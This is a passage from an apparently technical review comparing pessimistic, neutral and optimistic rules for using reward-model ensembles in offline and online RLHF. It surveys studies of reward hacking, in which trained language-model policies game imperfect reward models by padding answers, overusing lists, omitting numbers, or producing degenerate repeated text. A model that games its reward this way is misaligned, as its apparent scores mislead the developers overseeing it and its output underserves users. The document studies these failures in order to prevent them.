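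However, e^{1/β} grows quickly as the penalty weakens. It is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and more than 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. With a weak penalty, "covered to some extent" can therefore mean hardly covered at all. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes the trade-off in the existing theory. Neutral methods reach the fast rate if the data cover every policy. They also reach it if the data cover the reference policy, but the amount of data needed then grows exponentially with 1/β. With lower confidence bounds, single-policy coverage is enough, and the amount needed grows only polynomially. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), the best such bound on the loss grows only in proportion to 1/β.

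The same pattern appears in tasks with several steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) obtains the 1/ε rate without pessimism, then removes the explicit exponential dependence on the strength of regularization and the number of steps by adding pessimism. All these exponentials come from upper bounds, so they do not prove that neutral methods need that much data. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) finds that a KL penalty alone is enough to reach a stable equilibrium between several learners. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether pessimism is necessary "at large temperatures" (temperature is a common name for β).

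These results assume that the data cover the reference policy, and that assumption can fail in practice. Developers often train small models on comparisons between responses from other companies' models, without access to the probabilities those models gave the responses. Barla and colleagues designed their ensemble of policies for this situation, training each policy on a separate part of the comparisons. For finite numbers of prompts and responses, they prove a guarantee that needs only single-policy coverage and no knowledge of where the data came from. In their analysis, the best ensemble size is the smallest one that guarantees pessimism, because adding more members leaves each with less data.

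### The case against a special status for pessimism

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenge the idea that theory singles out pessimism as the best offline rule. They consider k options, with nᵢ noisy observations of option i, and rules that pick the option with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{a}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

A negative a gives a lower confidence bound, a positive a gives an upper one, and a = 0 gives the neutral rule. They prove that every rule has a worst-case expected loss of at least about 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of observations of the least-sampled option. They also prove that all the rules above come within a logarithmic factor of this limit, as long as the magnitude of a is no larger than an ordinary confidence interval requires, so optimism is about as good as pessimism in the worst case.

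To see why, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one option has 10,000 observations and is worth 0.5, and that the other has a single observation. A pessimist picks the familiar option and can lose 0.5 if an adversary makes the other worth 1, while an optimist picks the unfamiliar option and can lose 0.5 if the adversary makes it worth 0. This doesn't contradict the guarantees for pessimism, which limit the loss according to how well the data cover a good option. Xiao and colleagues let the adversary choose which option is good, and against a pessimist the adversary chooses the one with the least data.

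Since the worst case doesn't distinguish between the rules, Xiao and colleagues ask whether any rule is close to the best on every individual problem. They compare a rule's loss on each problem with the smallest loss achieved there by any rule with a near-optimal worst case. They build two mirror-image problems with the same two options, one where the first option is better and one where the second is. A rule biased towards the first option does very well on the first problem and worse on the second. The neutral rule is the best compromise, but its loss on each problem is many times that of the rule with the right bias. This ratio grows without limit as data accumulate, so no rule is close to the best on every problem.

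The result compares ratios, so a biased rule can be vastly better in proportion and still make no practical difference. With 100 observations of each option, for example, the construction gives the options true rewards of 1 and 0, and the neutral rule picks the wrong one less than once in a trillion times. All the rules compared have losses of at most some constant divided by √n_min, so the choice between them matters mainly when some options have very little data.

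### When each rule wins

Xiao and colleagues describe a case where the choice between optimism and pessimism does matter. Some options have high rewards and others have low ones, and the data collectors tried a few options many times and the rest not at all. If they tried at least one good option and no bad ones, the pessimistic rule picks a good option they tried, while the optimistic rule picks a bad one they didn't. If they tried all the bad options and none of the good ones, the pessimistic rule picks a bad option, while the optimistic rule is sure to pick a good one.

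They checked this by simulating 100 options whose true rewards were spaced 0.01 apart, with a maximum of 1. The observations had a standard deviation of 1, and each result was an average over 500 runs. The pessimistic rule lost the least when either the best or the tenth-best option received 30% of the data and the other 99 shared the rest equally. The optimistic rule lost the least when the best option received only about one observation in 10,000, and when the ten best options were all very rare in the data.

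The conditions for an optimistic win are much more demanding. A pessimist needs plenty of data on one good option, but an optimist needs plenty on all the worse ones. Xiao and colleagues turn this into a counting argument. Suppose that m of the k options have unlimited data and the others have one observation each, with every choice of the m options equally likely. The pessimistic rule then has a smaller bound on its loss than the optimistic rule with a probability of at least

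$$1 - \frac{1}{\binom{k}{m}}$$

The only possible exception is when the m well-covered options are the m worst. With two options, one of them well covered, the formula gives 50%, so neither rule has an advantage. With ten options, five of them well covered, it gives 99.6%.

The argument compares bounds on the losses instead of the losses themselves, but simulations support it. With two options, each rule was better on half of the problems. As the number of options grew, with a random half or quarter of them well covered, the share of problems on which pessimism was the best of the three rules quickly approached 100%.

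The pessimist's advantage can be large. If a random 50 of the 100 options have unlimited data, the best of those 50 is on average about the second best overall, so the pessimist loses roughly 0.01. The optimist picks an option with a single observation and loses about 0.3.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a criterion under which pessimism performs best. They divide the loss on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's reward if you already knew which option was best. This ratio grows at most like the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data for the pessimistic rule, but it can grow much faster for the optimistic and neutral rules. For example, suppose the best option gets more and more observations, while an option worth 0.1 less has only one. The best option's reward becomes easy to estimate, but the optimistic rule still loses at least 0.05 on average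 and the neutral rule about 0.046.

This criterion favours pessimism partly by design, because it allows large losses when the data contain little information about the best option, which is when pessimists do badly. A criterion based on how well the data cover the bad options would favour optimism for similar reasons. Xiao and colleagues therefore present the result as a characterization of when pessimism helps. The counting argument seems stronger because its assumption is easy to check against a real problem, by asking whether the well-covered options were chosen without regard to quality or were unusually bad.

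### The minimum rule in control tasks

Offline learning for machines faces the same problem, and some researchers have used ensembles there in much the same way as in RLHF. In *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) train several models to predict how a system will respond to an action. The policy then trains inside these models. At each step, it receives the lowest reward any model predicts and moves to the next state predicted by that same model.

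Swazinna and colleagues combine the minimum reward estimate with a penalty for actions that differ from those of the original controller, and a number λ sets the balance. At λ = 0 the policy imitates the original controller, and at λ = 1 it maximizes the pessimistic reward estimate without any penalty. In a simple two-dimensional world, 1,000 recorded interactions made the models accurate enough that λ = 1 worked best. They warn that the penalty will still be needed when the data are scarce or come from a poor controller.

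The right amount of caution is hard to find offline, because comparing settings requires trying them. Swazinna and colleagues train one policy for all values of λ and let the user raise λ from 0 after deployment, stopping when performance gets worse. They tested this on 16 datasets from an industrial benchmark. Performance usually changed smoothly with λ, so in many cases a user could find a good setting with almost no loss in performance along the way. Users could match the best existing offline methods, but only by watching how the policy performed, and a purely offline method doesn't have that feedback.

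### A language model trained on its own responses

Suppose a developer collects comparisons between a language model's ordinary responses, trains a reward-model ensemble on them, and optimizes the model without further feedback. The well-covered responses are then the kind the model already writes, and for most everyday prompts some of them are good. The responses with little coverage include some good ones the model doesn't usually write, but also an enormous number of strange and useless texts. This looks much more like the case where pessimism does better, since optimism would do better only if the data covered nearly every way of writing a bad answer.

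Hard problems are a possible exception. In Afrin and Shihab's maths audit, every sampled answer was wrong for 76 of the 120 problems. A pessimistic method that stays close to such answers will stay wrong. But an optimistic one would do better only if the unfamiliar answers with the highest upper bounds were usually correct, and most unfamiliar answers are wrong too. Checking them against an answer key would help a great deal, but that would be new feedback, so the problem would no longer be offline. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) makes the same distinction, using a pessimistic method for fixed data and an optimistic one for continuing feedback.

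The advantage of pessimism also depends on the comparisons covering some responses better than others. If best-of-n chooses among a few ordinary responses with similar margins, all three rules will tend to pick the same one. Their choices differ more as optimization pushes the policy towards responses that the comparisons cover less well. Shrinkage could do better than a lower bound if the developer knew how good unfamiliar responses usually are, but developers rarely know this about the strange responses that cause the most trouble.

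A bigger problem is that the lowest score in an ensemble may not be a lower bound on a response's true quality. If five models have independent errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative, all five overrate a given response one time in 32. Among 10,000 responses, all five would overrate about 300, and choosing the response with the highest minimum makes it more likely that one of these is picked. It would take 18 such models to have a 95% chance that the minimum is a valid bound for all 10,000.

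Adding models doesn't help with errors that all the models share, such as overrating the padded response C. The guarantee would cover C only with a margin of at least 1.5, but C's five scores differ by only 0.2, so there is no reason to infer from them that the margin should be that wide.

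## What happened when language models were optimized against cautious ensembles?

In the first study of ensembles as a defence against reward hacking in language-model training, Coste and colleagues compared the mean rule with two pessimistic rules, the min rule and a variance penalty. Instead of human judges, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to score two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, then trained five much smaller reward models on the resulting preferences. Finally, they optimized a policy against the small models and tracked the gold model's scores.

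The five small models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and in the order of the training examples. In one version of the experiment, Coste and colleagues swapped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

They first tested best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, all three rules ended with gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With swapped labels, the advantage was up to about 75%. Since a reward score has no natural zero point, the direction of these results means more than the percentages. The rules differed mainly when labels were swapped: the gold score eventually fell under the mean rule as the search got stronger, but never under the min rule or the variance penalty.

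Coste and colleagues found reward hacking harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, for which they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, both pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking but did not stop it. A penalty of β = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty 20 times as large (β = 0.2), and the policy then performed significantly worse. With noisy labels, the mean rule did best at β = 0.1.

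A penalty of 0.01 barely restrains the best policy for a fixed reward, and after 3,000 training steps the trained policy is surely still far from that optimum. Hacking did not appear within those 3,000 steps, but it might have in a longer run.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five models disagreed about the policy's responses. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. A policy trained on the average therefore moves towards responses that the models score differently, like B in the running example.

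### Human labels and different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. From the 25 reward models for each task and model size, they built two kinds of five-member ensemble: one whose members shared a pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and one whose members each had a different pretraining seed.

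The table gives their best-of-n results, with 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies per prompt. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen response above one from the unoptimized policy.

| Rule | Summaries, 220M reward models | Summaries, 3B | Assistant, 220M | Assistant, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.9% |
| Mean, fine-tuning seeds | 70.0% | 87.3% | 74.1% | 80.5% |
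| Mean, pretraining seeds | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation, pretraining seeds | 73.1% | 89.5% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| Min, pretraining seeds | 72.7% | 88.3% | 74.1% | 79.2% |

Eisenstein and colleagues describe the min rule as worse than the alternatives overall. In these results it trails the mean by 1 to 2.5 points in three columns and leads slightly in the first, where the reward models are smallest. They suggest that variance between models is a bigger problem at small sizes, which would explain why the more cautious rule does better there. Varying the pretraining seed helped the mean rule in every column.

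With 3B models, the reward model used to pick the best of 64 summaries scored its pick 2.21 points above an average summary. Other reward models with the same pretraining scored that summary 1.96 points above average, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.68 points above. Some of the overestimate thus comes from the pretrained network, and an ensemble whose members all share that network can't expose it.

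The differences grew under reinforcement learning, where the policy moves much further from its starting point. The next table shows the larger reward model's average score for the assistant's replies after training against 220M reward models.

| Training reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean, fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
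| Mean minus standard deviation, fine-tuning seeds | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Mean, pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Mean minus standard deviation, pretraining seeds | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Weakening the KL penalty gave the policy more freedom, and with a single reward model its replies got steadily worse. Every ensemble delayed this decline without preventing it. At the weakest penalty, changing the pretraining seeds raised the mean rule's result by more than a point. Subtracting the standard deviation raised the result for one kind of ensemble by 0.2 points and lowered it for the other by 0.6, so the pessimistic rule had no consistent advantage in these runs. With 3B reward models, the scores kept rising in most runs, even at weak penalties.

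Some of that rise may be illusory, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones and may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to compare responses. The ensembles' results again beat those of single models. But these comparisons showed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model had, with win rates falling as the policy moved away from its starting point.

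### Habits that every reward model encouraged

Eisenstein and colleagues then found five changes in the trained policies' writing that the preference data did not justify and that ensembles did not prevent.

After training against the mean of the ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies contained a list. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies contained one, so annotators showed no preference for lists. The summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences.

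The other two changes came from a third task, in which the reward models judged whether a news summary was consistent with its source. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Omitting numbers avoids errors in them, which earns a high score for accuracy, but it also leaves out much of what a reader wants to know. This happened with all the reward models, and ensembles brought only small gains on this task.

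These tests used the mean rule. Training against three of the five members individually produced about as many lists as training against the ensemble did, so the preference for lists may have been weaker in the other two. If so, the min rule might have slowed this habit, though it would not have slowed one that all five rewarded strongly. Eisenstein and colleagues explain such agreement by noting that all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. In their account, ensembles underestimate uncertainty there, but estimate it well for cases near the boundary between good and bad.

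### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate reward hacking in best-of-n, and that a small KL penalty removes what remains in PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Weaker ensembles don't explain the difference, since the second study varied the pretraining, which made its ensembles more effective.

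A more likely reason is that the studies defined a good response differently. In the first, a response was good if the gold model scored it highly. If the gold model overrated padding, the small models would learn to overrate it too, and a padded response would count as an improvement. The experiment could detect where the small models failed to imitate the gold model, but not errors they learned from it. Eisenstein and colleagues had a better chance of finding such errors because they used human labels and a second judge, and also examined the responses.

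The label noise may also have mattered. Randomly swapping labels makes a reward model less reliable, but it doesn't systematically favour lists or long answers. Human annotators can have consistent biases, and every reward model trained on their labels can learn the same ones.

The studies also applied different amounts of optimization pressure. Best-of-12,500 moves the output about 8.4 nats from the reference policy, while the best-of-64 search that Eisenstein and colleagues used moves it only about 3.2. The smaller search may not have exposed the mean rule's weakness, which would help explain why the rule did so well in their results. In reinforcement learning they applied more pressure, training for 20,000 steps on the assistant and Reddit tasks, enough to roughly converge at each KL penalty. They point out that following a single run, as Coste and colleagues did, can understate the reward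 a policy could reach at a given KL distance.

### Detecting unfamiliar responses with one reward model

The reward models in an ensemble can give similar scores even to text far from their training data, so Eisenstein and colleagues recommended methods that explicitly represent distance from that data. Several later methods do this with a single reward model, which also avoids keeping several in memory.

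Zhang and colleagues, who train against the worst plausible settings of a reward model's final layer, estimate uncertainty from the features e(x, y) that feed into that layer:

$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^{\top} M^{-1} e(x,y)}$$

where M summarizes the features of all the responses in the preference data, and b sets the width of the confidence interval. Suppose there are only two features, and M has the values 10,000 and 1 on its diagonal because the data contain many examples with the first feature and hardly any with the second. A response with only the first feature then has an uncertainty of 0.01b, and one with only the second has an uncertainty of b. This estimate is cheap because M needs to be inverted only once. Computing M requires the original preference data, however, and the supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network.

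Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt a technique from exploration in reinforcement learning. Some systems train a small network to predict the output of a fixed one, then seek out situations where the prediction error is large, because that suggests something new. Yu and colleagues use the error as a penalty instead, an approach they call caution. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, and in best-of-n they subtract the squared prediction error from each response's score.

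They tested it with a 3B language model and up to 512 answers per question. The small network's training examples came only from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MATH-500 contains harder maths, and BIG-Bench Hard contains other kinds of reasoning problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Selection rule | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, 512 answers | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, 512 answers | BIG-Bench Hard, peak | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 answers |
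|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On the school problems, caution removed most of the loss caused by a larger search. On the two harder sets, the best rule did not use the reward model and picked the most typical-looking answer. This is good evidence that the reward model's scores were misleading on those sets, but weaker evidence that a cautious rule can separate reliable scores from unreliable ones.

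Part of the benefit probably comes from the format of the answers. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the cautious method moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first. Typical answers to school problems follow the format, so preferring them helps even when the method has no information about the mathematics.

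When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best mixture using the original features. A predictor that was too capable also worked less well, because it could predict the features of strange responses too. They also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting with Gaussian responses and linear rewards, where the reward model errs only in directions that don't affect the true reward.

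### Keeping to words the reward model has seen

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, look for unfamiliar text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They give the reward model a second output, which predicts the next token in the responses it learned from. If the policy produces a token that those responses would never contain at that point, training assigns it the lowest possible value. Otherwise the value doesn't change. Because a network gives every token some probability, an implementation has to treat probabilities below a small threshold as zero.

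Dai and colleagues' method differs from a KL penalty, which also discourages familiar responses if the reference policy rarely produces them. They prove that an idealized version of the method keeps improving the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

One test of whether reward models are less reliable on responses with unsupported tokens compared a small reward model's preferences with those of an 8B gold model. The two agreed on 75.9% of comparisons when the policy's response contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% when it contained unsupported ones. Random guessing would give 50%.

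Dai and colleagues then trained a 7B policy against reward models of three sizes. Their method reached the highest gold score at every size, and the score kept rising. They report that most of the alternatives suffered from reward hacking, including four-model ensembles with either the min rule or a variance penalty. The count of unsupported tokens rose sharply when hacking began under the older methods, but stayed low under theirs.

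The method assumes that the reward model is right about familiar responses, a limitation that Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The method would probably not have prevented the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed. Lists appeared in 8% of the human data, so the tokens that begin a list would count as supported, and the policy could use them in every reply without a penalty.

### Does the update go in the right direction?

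In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) start from how training uses the scores. In a common family of algorithms, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An error in the score that changes the advantage's sign therefore pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

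For each response j, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign of its advantage:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

Here A is the advantage, h is the response's list of features, and h̄ is the group's average list. They then multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error they want to guard against.

Suppose ε is 0.3. A response with an advantage of 2 and features 4 units from the average has Δ = 0.5, and its advantage shrinks to 0.8. A response at the same distance with an advantage of −2 moves to −0.8. A response with an advantage of 0.5 and features 2 units from the average has Δ = 0.25, and its advantage becomes −0.1, so training makes it slightly less likely.

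A pessimistic rule would push the second response further down because its score is uncertain. This method pulls it up towards the average, so it resembles shrinkage more than pessimism. It guards against changing the policy on weak evidence, whether that would make a response more or less likely.

Ono and colleagues compared it with other methods on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions that Coste and colleagues had also used. Their policies came from Pythia and Qwen2.5, two families of open models. The table shows how often a stronger model preferred the policy's response to the reference answer. People wrote the reference answers for the summaries.

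| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Single reward model | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Three-model ensemble with uncertainty penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
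| Supported tokens | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| Worst-case final layer | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Sign robustness | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The fourth and fifth rows are Ono and colleagues' own implementations of the methods by Dai and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, for which they found no public code. Several entries come from a single run. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, which probably makes all the trained policies look somewhat better than they are.

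The ensemble did worse than a single reward model in all four summary columns and better in both AlpacaFarm columns. Its members were smaller than the single reward model, but using larger members didn't fix the problem, and the win rate for Pythia 1B was 5.9%. One of its summaries was mostly the word "help" repeated. Presumably the three members agreed closely enough about such text that the penalty had little effect. Eisenstein and colleagues got good results from ensembles on Reddit summaries, so the task alone doesn't explain the failure.

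The gap between 21.0% and 60.0% for Pythia 1B overstates what sign robustness adds. The run with a single reward model reached 55.8% before it collapsed, while the sign-robust run peaked at 62.1%. If a developer could stop each run at its peak, the advantage would be about six points. Finding the peak requires some access to the true reward, though, so a method that doesn't collapse is still valuable.

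Most of the gain also comes from giving less weight to responses with near-average scores, and has little to do with unfamiliar features. When Ono and colleagues used only the size of the advantage and ignored the features, the win rate was still 54.3%.

A second judge from an unrelated model family ranked the methods in the same order. With a very weak KL penalty of 0.001, the sign-robust policy also collapsed. The sign-robust method helped most when the reward model was trained on about 116,000 comparisons. With 20 times as many comparisons, the single reward model reached 64.1% and the best sign-robust setting reached 56.1%, although the reward model was by then overfitting its data.

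### What cheaper estimates gain and lose

An ensemble's main drawback is its memory use, because all its members have to be available while the policy trains. The added training time can be small. In Ono and colleagues' tests with Pythia 1B, a training step took about 7.5 seconds with a single reward model, with three smaller ones, or with sign robustness. It took 9.9 seconds with the supported-token method and 10.9 seconds with the worst-case final layer. Zhang and colleagues describe a compromise in which the members share one large network and each adds a small trained module (LoRA). This saves memory, but every module still has to score every response.

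A method that uses only one reward model gives up the benefit of averaging. If that model overrates a familiar kind of response because of its random seed, no measure of unfamiliarity will reveal the mistake, but averaging its score with those of four other models might offset it. In the best-of-n results of Eisenstein and colleagues, the plain average of five models, with no penalty for uncertainty, beat a single model in every column.

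However, a method that relies on distance from the training data can mistakenly penalize a good response for being unfamiliar, even when five reward models would have agreed about it. It will also fail to flag the padded response C if padding is common in the training data, because C will then look familiar.

### The missing test of optimism

None of these experiments tested optimization against the max rule, or against a reward with an uncertainty bonus, with fixed reward models. The case against optimism in this setting therefore rests on theory and on comparisons of the mean rule with more cautious ones.

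Some of that comparison is clear evidence against optimism. In the noisy experiments by Coste and colleagues, the mean rule already led the policy towards responses on which the reward models disagreed, and a bonus for disagreement would add a direct incentive to seek them out. Yu and colleagues found that, with 512 answers per question, shifting a fifth of the weight from the reward model to the caution penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.2% to 72.5%. If accuracy changes smoothly with the weight, a small bonus for unfamiliarity would lower accuracy by a similar amount.

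The results of Eisenstein and colleagues are harder to extrapolate. With 3B reward models, the mean rule did slightly better than both pessimistic rules in best-of-n. A slight bonus might have done better still, or the mean might already be the best choice. The max rule is a much bigger step from the mean than a slight bonus, so small differences near the mean are a poor guide to how it would perform.

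Yu and colleagues also mention earlier work that used curiosity to encourage exploration in language models' reasoning. They describe its results as mixed and suspect that training the novelty detector from scratch made it less effective. A novelty bonus differs from trusting the highest score in an ensemble, so that work wouldn't settle the question.

The missing comparison would take little extra work for best-of-n. Once five reward models have scored 64 responses to a prompt, a researcher could rank the responses by their highest score without generating more responses or doing further training, and would only need a judge to evaluate the new top-ranked responses. Reinforcement learning would require a separate training run for each scoring rule, ideally with several KL penalties, because a strong penalty could hide the difference between the rules.

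## Why can optimism help when feedback keeps arriving?

An optimistic rule favours responses with wide uncertainty margins. When feedback keeps arriving, each response it picks receives a new judgement, which narrows that response's margin. With a fixed dataset, the margins never narrow. If a pessimistic rule avoids a good response, new feedback doesn't correct the mistake, because nobody judges a response that the policy never produces.

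In each round of online RLHF, the current policy generates responses to new prompts, people compare them, and the developer refits the reward model and the policy to all the comparisons collected so far. The effect of optimism is easiest to see in a simpler problem, where people rate one response at a time.

### Two options over several rounds

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown rewards. In each round, a selection rule picks one option and receives a noisy rating of that option only.

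Suppose the ordinary response A has 900 ratings that average 1.0, and the unusual response B has a single rating of 1.2. Each rating has a standard deviation of 1, and the margin is three standard errors, or 3/√n after n ratings. The margin is therefore 0.1 for A and 3 for B. The upper confidence bounds are 1.1 and 4.2, so the optimistic rule picks B.

Now suppose that B is really worth −1 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every new rating of it is exactly −1.

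| Ratings of B so far | Average | Margin | Upper bound | Optimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.20 | B |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 2.22 | B |
| 3 | −0.27 | 1.73 | 1.47 | B |
| 4 | −0.45 | 1.50 | 1.05 | A |

The optimistic rule tries B three times, loses 2 points each time, and returns to A. A neutral rule would have tried B once and lost 2 points. A pessimistic rule would have picked A from the start and lost nothing.

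If B is worth 4 instead, the pessimistic rule still picks A, because A's lower bound is 0.9 and B's is −1.8. The new rating narrows A's margin a little and leaves B's unchanged, so the rule picks A in every later round too. Over 100 rounds it gives up 300 points, while the optimistic rule gives up none. The neutral rule also picks B here, only because B's first rating happened to be higher than A's average. If B were worth 3 and its first rating had been 0.5, the neutral rule would have kept picking A forever. The optimistic rule would still have picked B, whose upper bound would have been 3.5.

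With these fixed margins, even an optimist can abandon a good option after a few unlucky ratings. Standard upper-confidence-bound rules, which date back to 1985 work by Lai and Robbins, therefore widen every margin slightly each round, so a neglected option eventually gets another try.

### Why the losses add up slowly

If every true reward lies within its margin, the optimistic rule's loss in a round is at most twice the margin of the option it picks. Let the margin after n ratings be c/√n. With k options, each rated at least once beforehand, the total loss over T rounds is then at most

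$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} 2b_t \;\le\; 4c\sqrt{kT}$$

where bₜ is the margin of the option picked in round t. With two options and c = 3, the average loss per round is at most 1.7 points over 100 rounds, 0.17 over 10,000 and 0.017 over a million. A pessimistic rule has no such guarantee, because the best option's margin never narrows if the rule never picks it.

A similar argument works for whole reward functions. Write J(r, π) for a policy's average reward under r minus its KL penalty. An optimist looks at every reward function that fits the data reasonably well, chooses the one with the highest achievable value, and uses the best policy for it. Call this pair rₜ and πₜ, and mark the true reward and its best policy with stars. If the true reward is among the candidates, J(rₜ, πₜ) is at least J(r*, π*), so

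$$J(r^*,\pi^*) - J(r^*,\pi_t) \;\le\; J(r_t,\pi_t) - J(r^*,\pi_t) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[r_t(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big]$$

The KL penalties cancel because both terms on the right of the inequality use the same policy. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which rₜ overrates the policy's own responses, and those are the responses that people judge next.

Optimism can help only if the feedback carries information about the chosen response. If the five reward models that overrated a response also supply the feedback, nothing corrects them. Comparisons can also fail because comparing two strange responses can show which is better without showing whether either beats A.

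The true reward also has to be among the candidate functions. If every candidate rises or falls steadily with length, but people prefer answers of medium length, more feedback cannot lead to the right function, and the inequality above may not hold. The padded response C, which all five models overrate, is a milder case because the developer can improve the models by retraining them on new judgements of it.

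Finally, the mistakes have to be small enough to make up for later. Regret adds up losses over all rounds, so losing 6 points early to gain 300 later counts as a success. The theorems also assume that rewards fall within a limited range, often between 0 and 1, which caps the loss from any single mistake. Medical advice that seriously injures someone in the first round doesn't meet this condition, because better advice later doesn't undo the injury.

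### Acting on one plausible reward function

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores without an explicit bonus. In each round it draws one reward function at random, with probability proportional to its plausibility given the data, and acts as though it were true.

In the two-option example where B is worth −1, a Bayesian with no prior opinion would try B with 58% probability in the first round. After one bad rating the probability would fall to 10%, after two to 1.4%, and after three to 0.2%. The probability falls as evidence against B grows, without anyone having to choose the width of a margin.

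With the ensemble of five reward models, the simplest version picks one model at random each round and follows it. Model 1 ranks B first and the other four rank C first, so the policy tries B in about a fifth of the rounds, whereas the max rule picks B every time. Because the policy follows only one model at a time, it also avoids combining different models' high scores, as the max rule does. However, no model ranks A first, so neither rule would find A, the good ordinary answer, until retraining corrected the scores of C.

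*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) studies the method for language models' preference data. In practice, it is hard to draw from the plausible reward functions when each one is a huge network. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) write in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that both confidence intervals and random draws of this kind have had limited success with deep networks.

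### Building optimism into the reward fit

Mei and colleagues therefore avoid estimating uncertainty and change the way they fit the reward function. Let ℓ(r) be the total Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons, and let J*(r) be the value of the best policy for r. Their method, VPO, chooses

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \big\{\ell(r) - s\,\alpha\, J^*(r)\big\}$$

where α sets the strength of the adjustment, and s is +1 when feedback keeps arriving and −1 when the data are fixed.

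Suppose that one reward function has a loss of 100 and a best achievable value of 1, while another has a slightly higher loss of 100.5 but a best achievable value of 4. With α = 0.5, the optimistic version scores them at 99.5 and 98.5 and selects the second, which has the lower score. The pessimistic version scores them at 100.5 and 102.5 and selects the first. If the optimistic policy then produces responses that the second function rates highly and people reject them, the losses might rise to 101 and 105. The optimistic scores would then be 100.5 and 103, so the optimistic version would switch to the first function.

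Finding J*(r) would normally mean training a policy for every candidate reward function. Mei and colleagues avoid this with the formula for the best policy, which they rearrange as

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;=\; \beta\log Z(x)$$

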